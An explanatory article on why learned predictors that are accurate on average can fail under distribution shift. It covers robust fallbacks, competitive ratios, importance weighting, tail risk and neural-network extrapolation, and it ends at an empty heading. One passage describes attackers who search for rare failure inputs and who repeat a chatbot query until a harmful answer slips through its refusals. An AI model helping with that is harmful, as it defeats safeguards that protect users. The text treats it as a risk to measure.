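# Why a learned predictor that is accurate on average can fail badly when its inputs shift, and how a robust fallback limits the loss

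## Average loss, worst-case loss and shifting inputs

A learned predictor is a model, usually a neural network, that engineers fit to past data and use to forecast something or propose an action. Such predictors forecast the weather, estimate electricity demand and help drive cars, often with smaller average errors than the methods they replace. But an average can hide large losses on unusual inputs, and it describes only the conditions under which it was measured. Researchers in machine learning and algorithm design have therefore looked for ways to pair a predictor with a more cautious method, called a robust fallback, to limit the damage from a bad prediction.

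Weather forecasting provides a well-documented case. In late June 2021, a heatwave hit the Pacific Northwest of North America. Temperatures reached 49.6 °C, 4.6 degrees above Canada's previous record, and more than 1,400 people died. In *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*, Pasche, Wider and colleagues (2024) ran three learned weather models (GraphCast, PanguWeather and FourCastNet) on those days and compared them with HRES, the physics-based high-resolution forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF. The learned models did better in an ordinary stretch of the following summer, but at the peak of the heatwave HRES had smaller temperature errors in forecasts up to six and a half days ahead. Beyond a week ahead, every model's errors were much larger than in the ordinary summer, reaching twice their usual size for HRES and three times or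 more for the learned models.

The 2021 heatwave illustrates how an average can mislead, but it is a poor guide to which forecast to trust today. Three days in one region are a small sample, and Pasche and colleagues advise caution about the exact ratios. Near Vancouver, Seattle and Portland, GraphCast and PanguWeather had errors about as large as those of HRES, and the learned models forecast a severe winter storm in February 2021 substantially better than HRES did. The models also date from 2022 and 2023. Newer systems forecast a range of possible outcomes instead of a single one, and *Beyond the record* (2026) found that they outperform leading physics-based systems on most variables, even beyond local historical records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) found the same for heat.

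### Two ways to measure loss

Loss measures how bad an output turned out to be, for example in degrees of error, money wasted or minutes lost. Average loss is the expected loss under a stated distribution, which gives the probability of each input. That distribution may or may not be the training distribution, which describes how often each input occurred in the data used to train the predictor.

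Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, write the average loss of a predictor h as the expectation of ℓ(y, h(x)), where x is the input, y the true outcome and ℓ the loss function. They take this expectation over the training conditions and again over the conditions of use. Even with the same predictor and loss function, the change in distribution alone can make the two averages very different.

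Worst-case loss is the largest loss over all possible inputs, however unlikely. Suppose a predictor has a loss of 1 on 99 days out of 100 and a loss of 50 on the remaining day, while an older method has a loss of 2 every day. The predictor's average loss is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.49, which is better than the older method's 2, but its worst-case loss is 50.

The older method in this example is a robust fallback because it does not depend on the predictor and its loss has a known limit. HRES only partly fits that description, since it runs independently of the learned models but nobody can set an upper limit on its error. Pasche and colleagues point out that physical laws constrain such a forecast but do not guarantee its accuracy. Strict limits are easier to find in problems simple enough for a proof.

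### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution of inputs the predictor receives in use. It comes in several forms, which need different remedies.

The mildest shift, usually called covariate shift, changes how often each input occurs but not the outcome it leads to. In the invented example above, if the share of bad days is p, the predictor's average loss is 1 + 49p, which exceeds the fallback's loss of 2 once p is above 1/49, or about 2%. The predictor therefore loses its advantage if bad days become slightly more than twice as common.

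Something similar happened to a fleet of driverless cars in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had designed its software to handle dark traffic signals. The cars treat them as four-way stops and occasionally request a confirmation check before proceeding. This had worked in smaller outages, but that Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, the requests piled up, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. The failure was in the confirmation procedure, which Waymo had sized for rare events. The company reports no wrong predictions.

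Hospitals saw a comparable change when COVID-19 arrived. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Between three weeks before and three weeks after the hospitals' first COVID-19 case, the daily share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients, and the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and the alerts may well have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average.

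In a concept shift, by contrast, the relation between input and outcome changes. Forecasters predict electricity demand from the weather, the calendar and recent consumption, assuming that similar days bring similar demand. Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020), in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared demand in Boston on 20 March 2019 and 20 March 2020, two weekdays with similar weather. Demand had two pronounced peaks in 2019 but was nearly flat in 2020, days after the stay-at-home orders began, with one small peak in the early evening.

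The effect on forecasts was uneven. On sampled April days, the Californian grid operator's day-ahead forecasts overshot demand by 1.28% in 2019 and by 5.39% in 2020, even though staff had by then spent weeks adjusting them. In Germany, the forecasts went from 3.51% too low to 2.49% too high, so the error shrank. These were the operators' published forecasts, which may not have come from learned models. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) tested a neural network and two other standard learned models directly, and some of their errors almost tripled during lockdown. Lockdown is a mixed case, because it also changed recent consumption, which is one of the inputs.

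Finally, inputs can appear that the training data did not contain at all. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls the appearance of new classes semantic shift, as when a classifier that learned from pictures of cars and bicycles is shown a horse. An input can also be new without belonging to a new class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night, and counts this as a covariate shift. That seems right, since a pedestrian is still a pedestrian in the dark. But if the training data contained no night images, the shift introduces a new kind of input rather than only changing how often familiar kinds appear.

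Chen and Xia show why inputs outside the support of the training distribution are a separate case. The support is roughly the set of inputs that have some chance of occurring under that distribution, and the training data determine no relation between input and outcome outside it. Two relations that agree everywhere on the support give any predictor the same average training loss, however much they differ elsewhere. Any claim about the new inputs therefore needs something beyond the training data. Chen and Xia's error bound pairs new inputs with nearby training inputs, uses outcomes from both settings, and assumes that the predictor's output changes no faster than a fixed rate as the input changes.

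### Decisions without knowledge of the future

Competitive analysis, a branch of algorithm theory, avoids the problem by assuming nothing about how inputs are distributed. It studies online algorithms, which must make each decision before the next part of the input is available. An online algorithm's loss is compared with the offline optimum, the lowest loss achievable by someone who knew the whole input from the start.

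The competitive ratio is the largest value, over all possible inputs, of the procedure's cost divided by the offline optimum, which is the lowest cost achievable with perfect foresight. If the ratio is 2, the procedure's cost is at most twice that optimum on every input. Because the guarantee covers each input separately, it holds however often each one occurs, so a distribution shift cannot break it as long as the inputs stay within the set the proof allows.

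Lykouris and Vassilvitskii (2018), in *Competitive caching with machine learned advice*, note that procedures that protect against the worst case can be overly cautious. Their example is caching, in which a computer must choose which item to remove from a small, fast memory when a new one arrives. If the memory holds k items, the competitive ratio of any procedure that doesn't use randomness grows at least in proportion to k, but real request sequences are rarely as difficult as the worst case.

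The standard small example is the ski-rental problem. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for B, but does not know the number of days, T, that the season will last. A skier who knew T would rent throughout if T were below B and otherwise buy on the first day, so the optimal offline cost is the smaller of T and B.

A skier who doesn't know how long the season will last can rent for B − 1 days and buy at the start of day B. If the season ends before day B, the skier has paid only T in rent, which is the optimum. If the season reaches day B, the skier has paid B − 1 in rent and B for the skis, a total of 2B − 1, while the optimum is B. The skier therefore pays at most 2 − 1/B times the optimum, or just under twice as much. With B = 100, the costs are as follows.

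| Season length | Offline optimum | Buy on day 1 | Always rent | Buy at the start of day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 days | 100 | 100 | 100 | 199 |
| 1,000 days | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 199 |

Buying at once can cost many times more than necessary if the season is short, as can renting throughout a long one. The break-even rule never costs that much more, but in any season of 100 days or more it costs almost twice as much as buying at once.

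No other fixed purchase day does better than day B. Suppose the skier plans to buy at the start of day k and the season ends that evening. The skier pays k − 1 + B. If k is at most B, the optimal cost is k and the ratio is 1 + (B − 1)/k, which is smallest at k = B, where it equals 2 − 1/B. If k is larger than B, the optimal cost is B and the ratio is at least 2. If the skier never buys, the ratio has no finite bound. The skier can improve on 2 − 1/B only by choosing the purchase day at random, which at best lowers the ratio of expected cost to optimal cost to e/(e − 1), about 1.58.

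### Consistency and robustness

A skier with a good forecast of the season's length should be able to beat the factor of 2, but the forecast may be wrong. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024) expresses the competitive ratio as a function c(η) of the prediction error η. In ski rental, η is the number of days by which the forecast misses. A procedure is β-consistent if its ratio is β when the prediction is perfect, so that c(0) = β, and γ-robust if c(η) never exceeds γ, however large the error.

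The break-even rule ignores forecasts, so its consistency and robustness are both just under 2. A skier who always followed the forecast would have a consistency of 1 but no finite robustness. Useful combinations lie between those extremes and usually involve a trade-off. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* that a procedure's robustness can be worse than the best ratio achievable without a prediction, because its designer has given up some protection for a better result when the prediction is right.

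Both numbers apply to extreme cases, but a predictor that is accurate on average is seldom perfect or completely wrong. Many papers therefore also prove how fast the ratio rises with the error, a property that Zhao and colleagues call smoothness.

This line of work took shape in 2018, when Lykouris and Vassilvitskii studied caching and Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar presented the first version of their paper on ski rental and job scheduling. *Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions* (2020) attributes the definitions of consistency and robustness to Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar, but those three credit Lykouris and Vassilvitskii with the concepts. They also say that an earlier paper by Medina and Vassilvitskii, on reserve prices in auctions, in a sense began the subject.

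In Lykouris and Vassilvitskii's paper, "robust" describes how gradually performance worsens as the predictor's error grows, and "competitive" refers to the cap that holds for any prediction. Later work mostly uses "robustness" for the cap, but definitions still vary slightly between papers, so two published ratios are not always directly comparable.

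## Why a low average loss says little about rare or new inputs

Suppose a learned predictor has a loss of 0.02 on ordinary inputs and 10 on a rare kind of input, while the robust fallback has a loss of 0.06 on every input. If one input in a thousand is rare, the predictor's average loss is 0.999 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 10, or about 0.030, which is half the fallback's. If the share of rare inputs rises to one in a hundred, the average is about 0.12, twice the fallback's. In general, if a share r of inputs is rare, the predictor's average loss is 0.02 + 9.98r, which exceeds the fallback's once r passes about 0.4%. An engineer who correctly measured an average loss of 0.030 before a shift could therefore end up with the worse method after it, even if 99% of inputs were still ordinary.

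The average limits rare losses only weakly. If losses are never negative, Markov's inequality says that the share of inputs with a loss of b or more is at most the average divided by b. An average of 0.030 therefore allows a loss of 10 on at most 0.3% of inputs, but it also allows a loss of 1,000 on one input in 50,000. When the rare loss is larger, a smaller shift is enough to make the fallback better. If the loss on the rare inputs were 100 instead of 10, the fallback would be better once they made up 0.04% of inputs.

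Similarly, a lower average cost does not imply a lower competitive ratio, or vice versa. Li, Yang and Ren (2022) point this out in *Expert-Calibrated Learning for Online Optimization with Switching Costs*, where they define both measures for problems such as energy scheduling. They add that a trained model can do very badly on some inputs even when the test distribution matches the training distribution. A shift makes such inputs more common.

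### What a test of limited size can rule out

If 0.1% of inputs are rare, the chance that 1,000 random test cases include none of them is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The tester would then measure an average loss of 0.02. Results from smaller tests can be more misleading. If 1% of inputs are rare and there are 100 test cases, the chance of seeing none is again about 37%, and the predictor's average loss would then appear to be a third of the fallback's when it is actually twice the fallback's.

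A test without failures still gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of n cases without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for small medical trials. For large n, this is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

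By that rule, 1,000 clean cases rule out failure rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. In the example, about 750 clean cases would show that the predictor beats the fallback on average, but only if the tester knows that the loss from a failure is at most 10. If the loss could be 100, the tester would need about 7,500 clean cases, and if it has no known limit, no number would be enough.

Driverless cars show how much testing it can take to measure rare failures. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock took the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles.

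Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's count of 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Injuries are common enough to compare, but the benchmark rate for human drivers implies only about three deaths over that distance, so the evidence on deaths is much weaker. The total is also weak evidence of how the cars handle unusual road conditions. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a Californian freeway, and six days later the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the recent incidents, so the fault behind them may not show up in its crash statistics.

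Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised another objection with Sataua: Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of those miles were driven by an older system. The rule of three has the same weakness because it assumes that neither the system nor its input distribution changes.

The more widely a model is used, the more likely it is to meet rare inputs that testing missed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically evaluate language models on hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A model that passes all 1,000 test cases could still fail three million times in a billion uses. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) describe a chat model that fails on one prompt in a hundred million. A million test prompts would probably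 include none that cause a failure, but ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred. Testers are more likely to find such failures if they oversample inputs that are likely to cause them, and they can correct for the oversampling afterwards, but they need some idea of where the failures are.

### Reweighting the old loss

If the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, there is an exact formula for the effect of a shift. Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the training distribution P, q(x) its probability under the distribution in use Q, and ℓ(x) the predictor's loss on x. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives

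E_Q[ℓ] = Σ q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · ℓ(x) = E_P[w · ℓ], where w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

The new average is therefore the old average with each input's loss weighted by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one. When rare inputs go from 0.1% to 1% of the total, their weight is 10, and the weight of ordinary inputs is 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. The weighted average is 0.001 × 10 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.991 × 0.02, or about 0.12, as found above.

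The old average loss and the largest weight, M, are enough to bound the new average loss. No input's contribution grows by more than a factor of M, so E_Q[ℓ] is at most M × E_P[ℓ]. In the example, this bound is 10 × 0.030 = 0.30, well above the true 0.12, because it also multiplies the ordinary losses by ten. The bound is exact only when all the loss falls on the inputs with the largest weight.

The formula gives no finite bound when some inputs that occur in use had no chance of occurring in training, because p(x) is zero for those inputs and w(x) is infinite. If they make up a share s of the new distribution and no loss exceeds L, the new average is at most M × E_P[ℓ] + s × L, where M is now the largest weight among the remaining inputs. But the training data do not determine L. It is 0.06 by assumption for the fallback in the example, while for a neural network it may be any value the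 loss function allows.

Weights can also grow without limit when the two distributions overlap everywhere. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri show in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* that this happens even with two bell curves of the same width and different centres. They prove that reweighting can still work if the average squared weight is finite. For bell curves, this requires the training distribution to be at least about 0.71 times as wide as the new one. In their experiment, they reweighted training examples to choose a classifier for a different distribution. Learning succeeded when the training data had 0.75 times the spread of the new data. At 0.3 times the spread, the classifier's error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 examples, because a few distant points had very large weights and largely determined the result.

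Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, found that in a fairly general setting an accurate estimate takes about e^D training cases, where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln w under the new distribution. If Q consists only of the example's rare inputs, every weight w is 1,000, so D is ln 1,000 and the formula gives 1,000 cases. It also takes 1,000 cases, on average, to meet one rare input.

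Modest shifts can require far more data when they affect many features. Suppose an input has 50 independent, normally distributed features and the mean of each moves by one standard deviation. Each feature contributes ½ to D, so D is 25 and e^D is about 72 billion. That figure is only a rough threshold, because Chatterjee and Diaconis left a range on either side of it undecided. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) settles that range with a necessary and sufficient condition.

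### A bound from unlabelled inputs

Density ratios are hard to compute for images or text, and the relation between inputs and outcomes may change as well. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that allows for both. It concerns classifiers that choose between two labels, and their error is the share of inputs they get wrong. Let S be the training conditions, T the new conditions, and H the set of classifiers from which the training procedure chooses. Then every classifier h in H satisfies

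error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + e*.

The term error_S(h) is the error under the training conditions. The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently the classifiers in H can behave in S and T. For each pair of classifiers in H, the rate at which the two disagree with each other may differ between S and T, and d(S, T) is twice the largest such difference. The joint error e* is the lowest sum of errors on S and T that any single classifier in H achieves.

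To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves e*. Wherever h is wrong in T, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so error_T(h) is at most error_T(h*) plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in T. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½ d(S, T) larger than their disagreement rate in S. In S, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most error_S(h) + error_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, since error_T(h*) + error_S(h*) is e*.

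An engineer can estimate the training error from the labelled training data. Estimating the divergence requires only unlabelled inputs from both settings. Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The more accurately it does this, the larger the divergence. Nobody can measure the joint error without labels from the new conditions, because it includes an error on T.

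Suppose a spam filter, one of Ben-David and colleagues' examples, gets a new user who receives exactly the same mix of email as everyone else but wants what others call spam and rejects the rest. The divergence is zero, but any classifier is wrong for the new user on every message it gets right for the old users. The joint error e* is therefore 1, and the bound allows any error at all. Ben-David and colleagues assume that e* is small, which is reasonable when users broadly agree on what spam is. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to replace the joint error with the error that one setting's true labels would have in the other, but computing that error also requires labels from the new conditions.

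Small shifts are difficult to detect even when the labels don't change. For finite samples, the bound has an extra term for the uncertainty in estimating d. For a fairly simple set of classifiers (with a VC dimension, a measure of flexibility, of 10), that term is still about 7 percentage points with a million unlabelled inputs from each setting. The shift in the example moves less than one percentage point of the inputs, but it raises the predictor's average loss from 0.030 to 0.12 because each added mistake has a loss of 10. A bound on the error rate counts every mistake equally. According to *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), the bound extends to other loss functions as long as the loss has an upper limit, so a user again needs to know how bad a failure can be.

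Better mathematics is unlikely to remove the need for assumptions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found cases in which the number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the training and new distributions are related. They also found that most of those examples can be unlabelled inputs from the new conditions, which are often cheap to collect.

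### When someone chooses the inputs

So far, inputs have been random draws, but spammers, hackers and people who try to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules choose theirs. In the example, someone who tries inputs at random needs about 1,000 attempts on average to find a rare one. If they can see that it worked, they can submit it again or submit small variations of it. Over 10,000 inputs, about 1,000 go to the search and the other 9,000 have a loss of 10 each, so the average loss is about 9 instead of 0.030. The predictor is the same, and only the weights on the inputs have changed. Once the attacker submits only rare inputs, the weight on those inputs is 1,000 instead of 1.

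Language models make this easier because their output is partly random. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have a small chance of producing a harmful answer, including queries the model usually refuses. If that chance is 1%, someone who repeats the query 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

A competitive ratio already allows for such an opponent, because it covers every input, however rare. In *Online Allocation with Replenishable Budgets*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) study this setting for the allocation of limited resources such as stored energy. They note that training a model on deliberately difficult inputs can help in practice, but that a worst-case guarantee remains hard to prove. Such a guarantee is also the safer choice when nobody is attacking but the system's own decisions affect its later inputs. For example, a robot's poor action can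 lead it into a position that it never reached in training.

### Measuring the tail

Tail measures fall between the average and the worst case, and describe the small share of inputs with the highest losses. One is a high percentile, the loss that only a stated share of inputs exceeds. Another is conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst share α of inputs. The example gives the following values.

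| Measure | Predictor, 0.1% rare | Predictor, 1% rare | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.030 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 99.5th percentile | 0.02 | 10 | 0.06 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 1.02 | 10 | 0.06 |
| Largest loss | 10 | 10 | 0.06 |

The percentile does not reflect the problem while rare inputs make up less than 0.5% of the total, and then it jumps to 10. The average of the worst 1% shows the problem in both columns. The average loss over the worst share α of inputs also equals the highest average loss that any distribution shift can cause, provided that no input becomes more than 1/α times as frequent. The most harmful shift within this limit makes those worst inputs 1/α times as frequent and removes all others. For a tenfold increase, α is 10%, and the average of the worst 10% is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.02, or 0.12. This is the exact loss after that shift, whereas the bound based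 on the largest weight gave 0.30.

Li and colleagues apply the percentile idea to the cost ratio. Their tail cost ratio compares an algorithm's cost with the offline optimum at a high percentile of inputs, leaving out the few worst. They distinguish this from training against a set of distributions, which in their view still targets an average, though over a wider range of inputs.

Estimating a tail requires either very many cases or a way to extrapolate from fewer. Jones and colleagues tried extrapolation on language models. For each test query, they measured the probability of a harmful answer, which is informative even if no harmful answer appears. On a suitable scale, the highest of these probabilities lie close to a straight line, so they fitted a line to the top ten and extended it to much larger numbers of queries. In tests on queries about dangerous substances, the forecast for the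 worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which extrapolated from the mean and spread of all the queries, was too low 72% of the time. The test queries and the later ones came from the same distribution, so typical behaviour predicted the extremes poorly even without any shift.

The line can give a poor forecast when a model behaves differently on a rare kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and it underestimated the highest probability of a response that began with an offensive word for all eleven language models they tested. They argue that no forecaster can do better from common inputs alone if a model's behaviour on them carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones. The example is an extreme case because a sample of ordinary inputs gives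 a loss of 0.02 every time, so there is no trend to extend. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst results continue the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60.

Every tail measure still depends on a stated distribution. An input with zero probability under that distribution does not affect any percentile or worst-share average, however high its loss. An attacker can also exceed the assumed limit on how much more frequent an input can become. In the example with 0.1% rare inputs, the average loss over the worst 1% is 1.02, which covers increases in frequency of up to a hundredfold. An attacker who submits only rare inputs makes them a thousand times as frequent, and the average loss rises to 10.

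## How neural networks behave outside their training data, and what training can change

A neural network produces an output for any input, however different that input is from the training data. That output depends on the network's design and on which of the many networks that fit the data the training procedure produced.

### Straight lines beyond the data

A network computes its output in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function. A common activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The graph of a ReLU unit is two straight lines that meet at a bend, and a network of such units with a single input has a graph made of straight segments. The graph has a finite number of bends, so it continues in a straight line beyond the last one.

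Suppose a ReLU network learns the function x² from examples between −1 and 1. The curve has slope 2 at x = 1, so the network's last segment has a slope close to 2 and continues roughly along the line 2x − 1. At x = 3 the network gives about 5, but the true value is 9. The error is about x² − (2x − 1) = (x − 1)², which reaches 81 at x = 10. A better fit between −1 and 1 doesn't help, because it only brings the last slope closer to 2.

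Other activation functions fail differently. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks to fit x² between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the output of a network of sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The output of a network of GELU units, a smoothed version of ReLU common in language models, grew in nearly straight lines on both sides. At x = 200 it was about 1,100 instead of 40,000. A single GELU unit flattens out in one direction, but 14 of the 15 networks they trained contained units facing both ways, so their outputs grew in both directions.

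More training examples from the same range mainly improve the fit within that range. For a network with twelve ReLU units, going from 5 to 150 examples cut the error on inputs between −3 and 3 from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the bends in its curve were better placed. The added examples contain no information about where the curve should bend outside that range.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a version of this for inputs with many dimensions. Along any direction from the origin, the output of a very wide two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line, and the deviation in its slope shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance from the origin. In their experiments, the outputs straightened almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. The networks failed to extend quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They extended linear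 functions well when the training data covered every direction, but made much larger errors when the data left some directions out, for example because certain inputs were always positive.

Engineers can stop the growth with layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) that one such step keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network within a finite limit for every input. They also trained small networks to predict a structural property of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger proteins. On held-out small proteins, the predictions explained about 60% of the variation with normalisation and 58% without it. On the larger proteins, they explained 50% with normalisation and 31% without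 it.

If the true outcomes have a known range, limiting the output also limits the loss. But the limit Ziomek and colleagues proved grows with the number of training examples, and it applies to an idealised network. A bounded output can also be wrong where a straight line would have been right. In their test on a linear function, the normalised networks levelled off outside the training range, while the plain network continued the line.

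### Drifting back to an average

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that, as inputs became less familiar, the outputs of many networks drifted towards a constant rather than continuing in straight lines. This constant is the fixed answer that minimises the average training loss. With squared error, it is the mean of the training outcomes. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data.

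Kang and colleagues trained image and text networks on eight datasets with three loss functions, five times each. They measured how unfamiliar a set of test inputs was by how well a simple classifier could tell it from the training data, much as Ben-David and colleagues had suggested. The more unfamiliar the inputs, the closer the network's outputs generally were to the best constant answer. Training inputs produced strong signals that lined up with the learned weights. Signals from unfamiliar inputs lined up less well, so they faded from layer to layer until the output depended largely on the biases, which on their own gave roughly the best constant answer.

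Whether this drift is safe depends on the constant answer. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues let a network either name one of ten classes or abstain, and trained it to predict the reward for each option. A correct class earned 1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. Always naming the same class would earn 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, compared with 0 for abstaining, so a network that falls back on averages will abstain. The network abstained more often as they added noise to the images. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images never abstained, and its rewards fell further.

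The constant answer offers no such protection for a forecast. A temperature model that drifted towards the mean in a heatwave would predict weather that was too cool, and squared-error training similarly pulls predictions of hard-to-foresee extremes towards the mean. Rocha and colleagues consider this failure more dangerous in some respects than runaway growth, because people are less likely to question a plausible middling value.

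The drift also has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits to mislead a classifier, its outputs moved away from the constant answer. In a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, blurring the pictures moved the estimates towards the average, but adding speckled noise raised them. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

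Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two patterns by claiming unbounded growth only for networks that have no normalisation and whose output can be any number. A classifier's probabilities cannot grow without bound because they cannot exceed 1. The number of values in each input probably matters too, since Kang and colleagues studied images and text, which have thousands of values per input, and saw the drift even in networks without normalisation.

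### Shortcut features

A network can also fail on inputs that combine familiar parts in a new way. This happens when it relies on a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on ink marks. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they considered cancerous, so the marks predicted cancer in those images. They would be missing if the classifier examined a patient before the doctor did.

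*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured the effect in a simulation with two features, shape and colour. Shape had the same relation to the label in training and test, while colour matched the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test. At p = 0.98, a predictor trained in the ordinary way was nearly 99% accurate on the training distribution and 14% accurate in the test. A predictor that used only shape was about 85% accurate on both.

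Anyone choosing between these predictors by their accuracy on familiar data would have picked the one that later failed. A total reversal like the one in the test is rare in practice, but the shape-only predictor would be better if more than about 16% of inputs came from the reversed conditions.

A similar trade-off appears in a more realistic task. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) trained a detector on images in which colour was linked to the type of vehicle. Strengthening the link from 0.75 to 0.9 raised the accuracy for trucks by 4.2%, but on test images without the link, it lowered the detection score for trucks by 21%.

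More data can reduce the problem if the training set contains enough examples that contradict the shortcut. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compared ordinary training on coloured digits with training on grey versions, which removed the colour shortcut. With 500 examples, accuracy under the shift was 69% after training on coloured digits and 82% after training on grey ones. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 90% and 93%, respectively.

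Ordinary training does not discourage shortcuts, because any feature that helps to predict the label lowers the training loss. The order in which a network learns features also matters. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a task in which the label depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither input alone helps to predict it. It proves that the standard training method learns an easier shortcut first. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that even simple linear classifiers use shortcuts in tasks that are easy to solve without them.

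Removing a shortcut after training can be difficult. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed and clean data and found that the damage was distributed across all the layers. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and later layers mostly by losing the feature that mattered.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In the shortcut examples, the training data favoured the wrong feature. In other cases, many predictors fit the training data equally well but behave differently on other inputs. This is called underspecification, and *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* illustrates it with a simulated epidemic.

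In the simulation, infected people transmit a disease at rate β and remain infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β and D separately. The simulation fitted both values to early data by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Different starting values for D led to equally good fits whose predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart.

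For example, if infections grow at a rate of 0.1 a day, each infection could last D = 1 day with a transmission rate of β = 1.1 a day, or D = 20 days with β = 0.15. In this model, the largest share of the population infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD is the number of people whom each early case infects. The peak is about 0.4% of the population for the short infection and 30% for the long one.

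The same thing happens in neural networks, which often have more adjustable weights than training examples. The 2020 paper also analysed very large networks with a random, untrained first layer. Two random draws of that layer gave the same error on the training distribution but could give very different errors after certain shifts. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) compared methods for training image classifiers when half the labels are random. Several methods gave almost the same accuracy, but their networks differed widely in how well they recognised unfamiliar images.

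Testers cannot tell such predictors apart with an ordinary test set. They can instead compare accuracy between subgroups, test on deliberately shifted data, or change one feature of an input and see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Each of these tests covers only the differences that someone thought to look for.

### When accuracy carries over to new conditions

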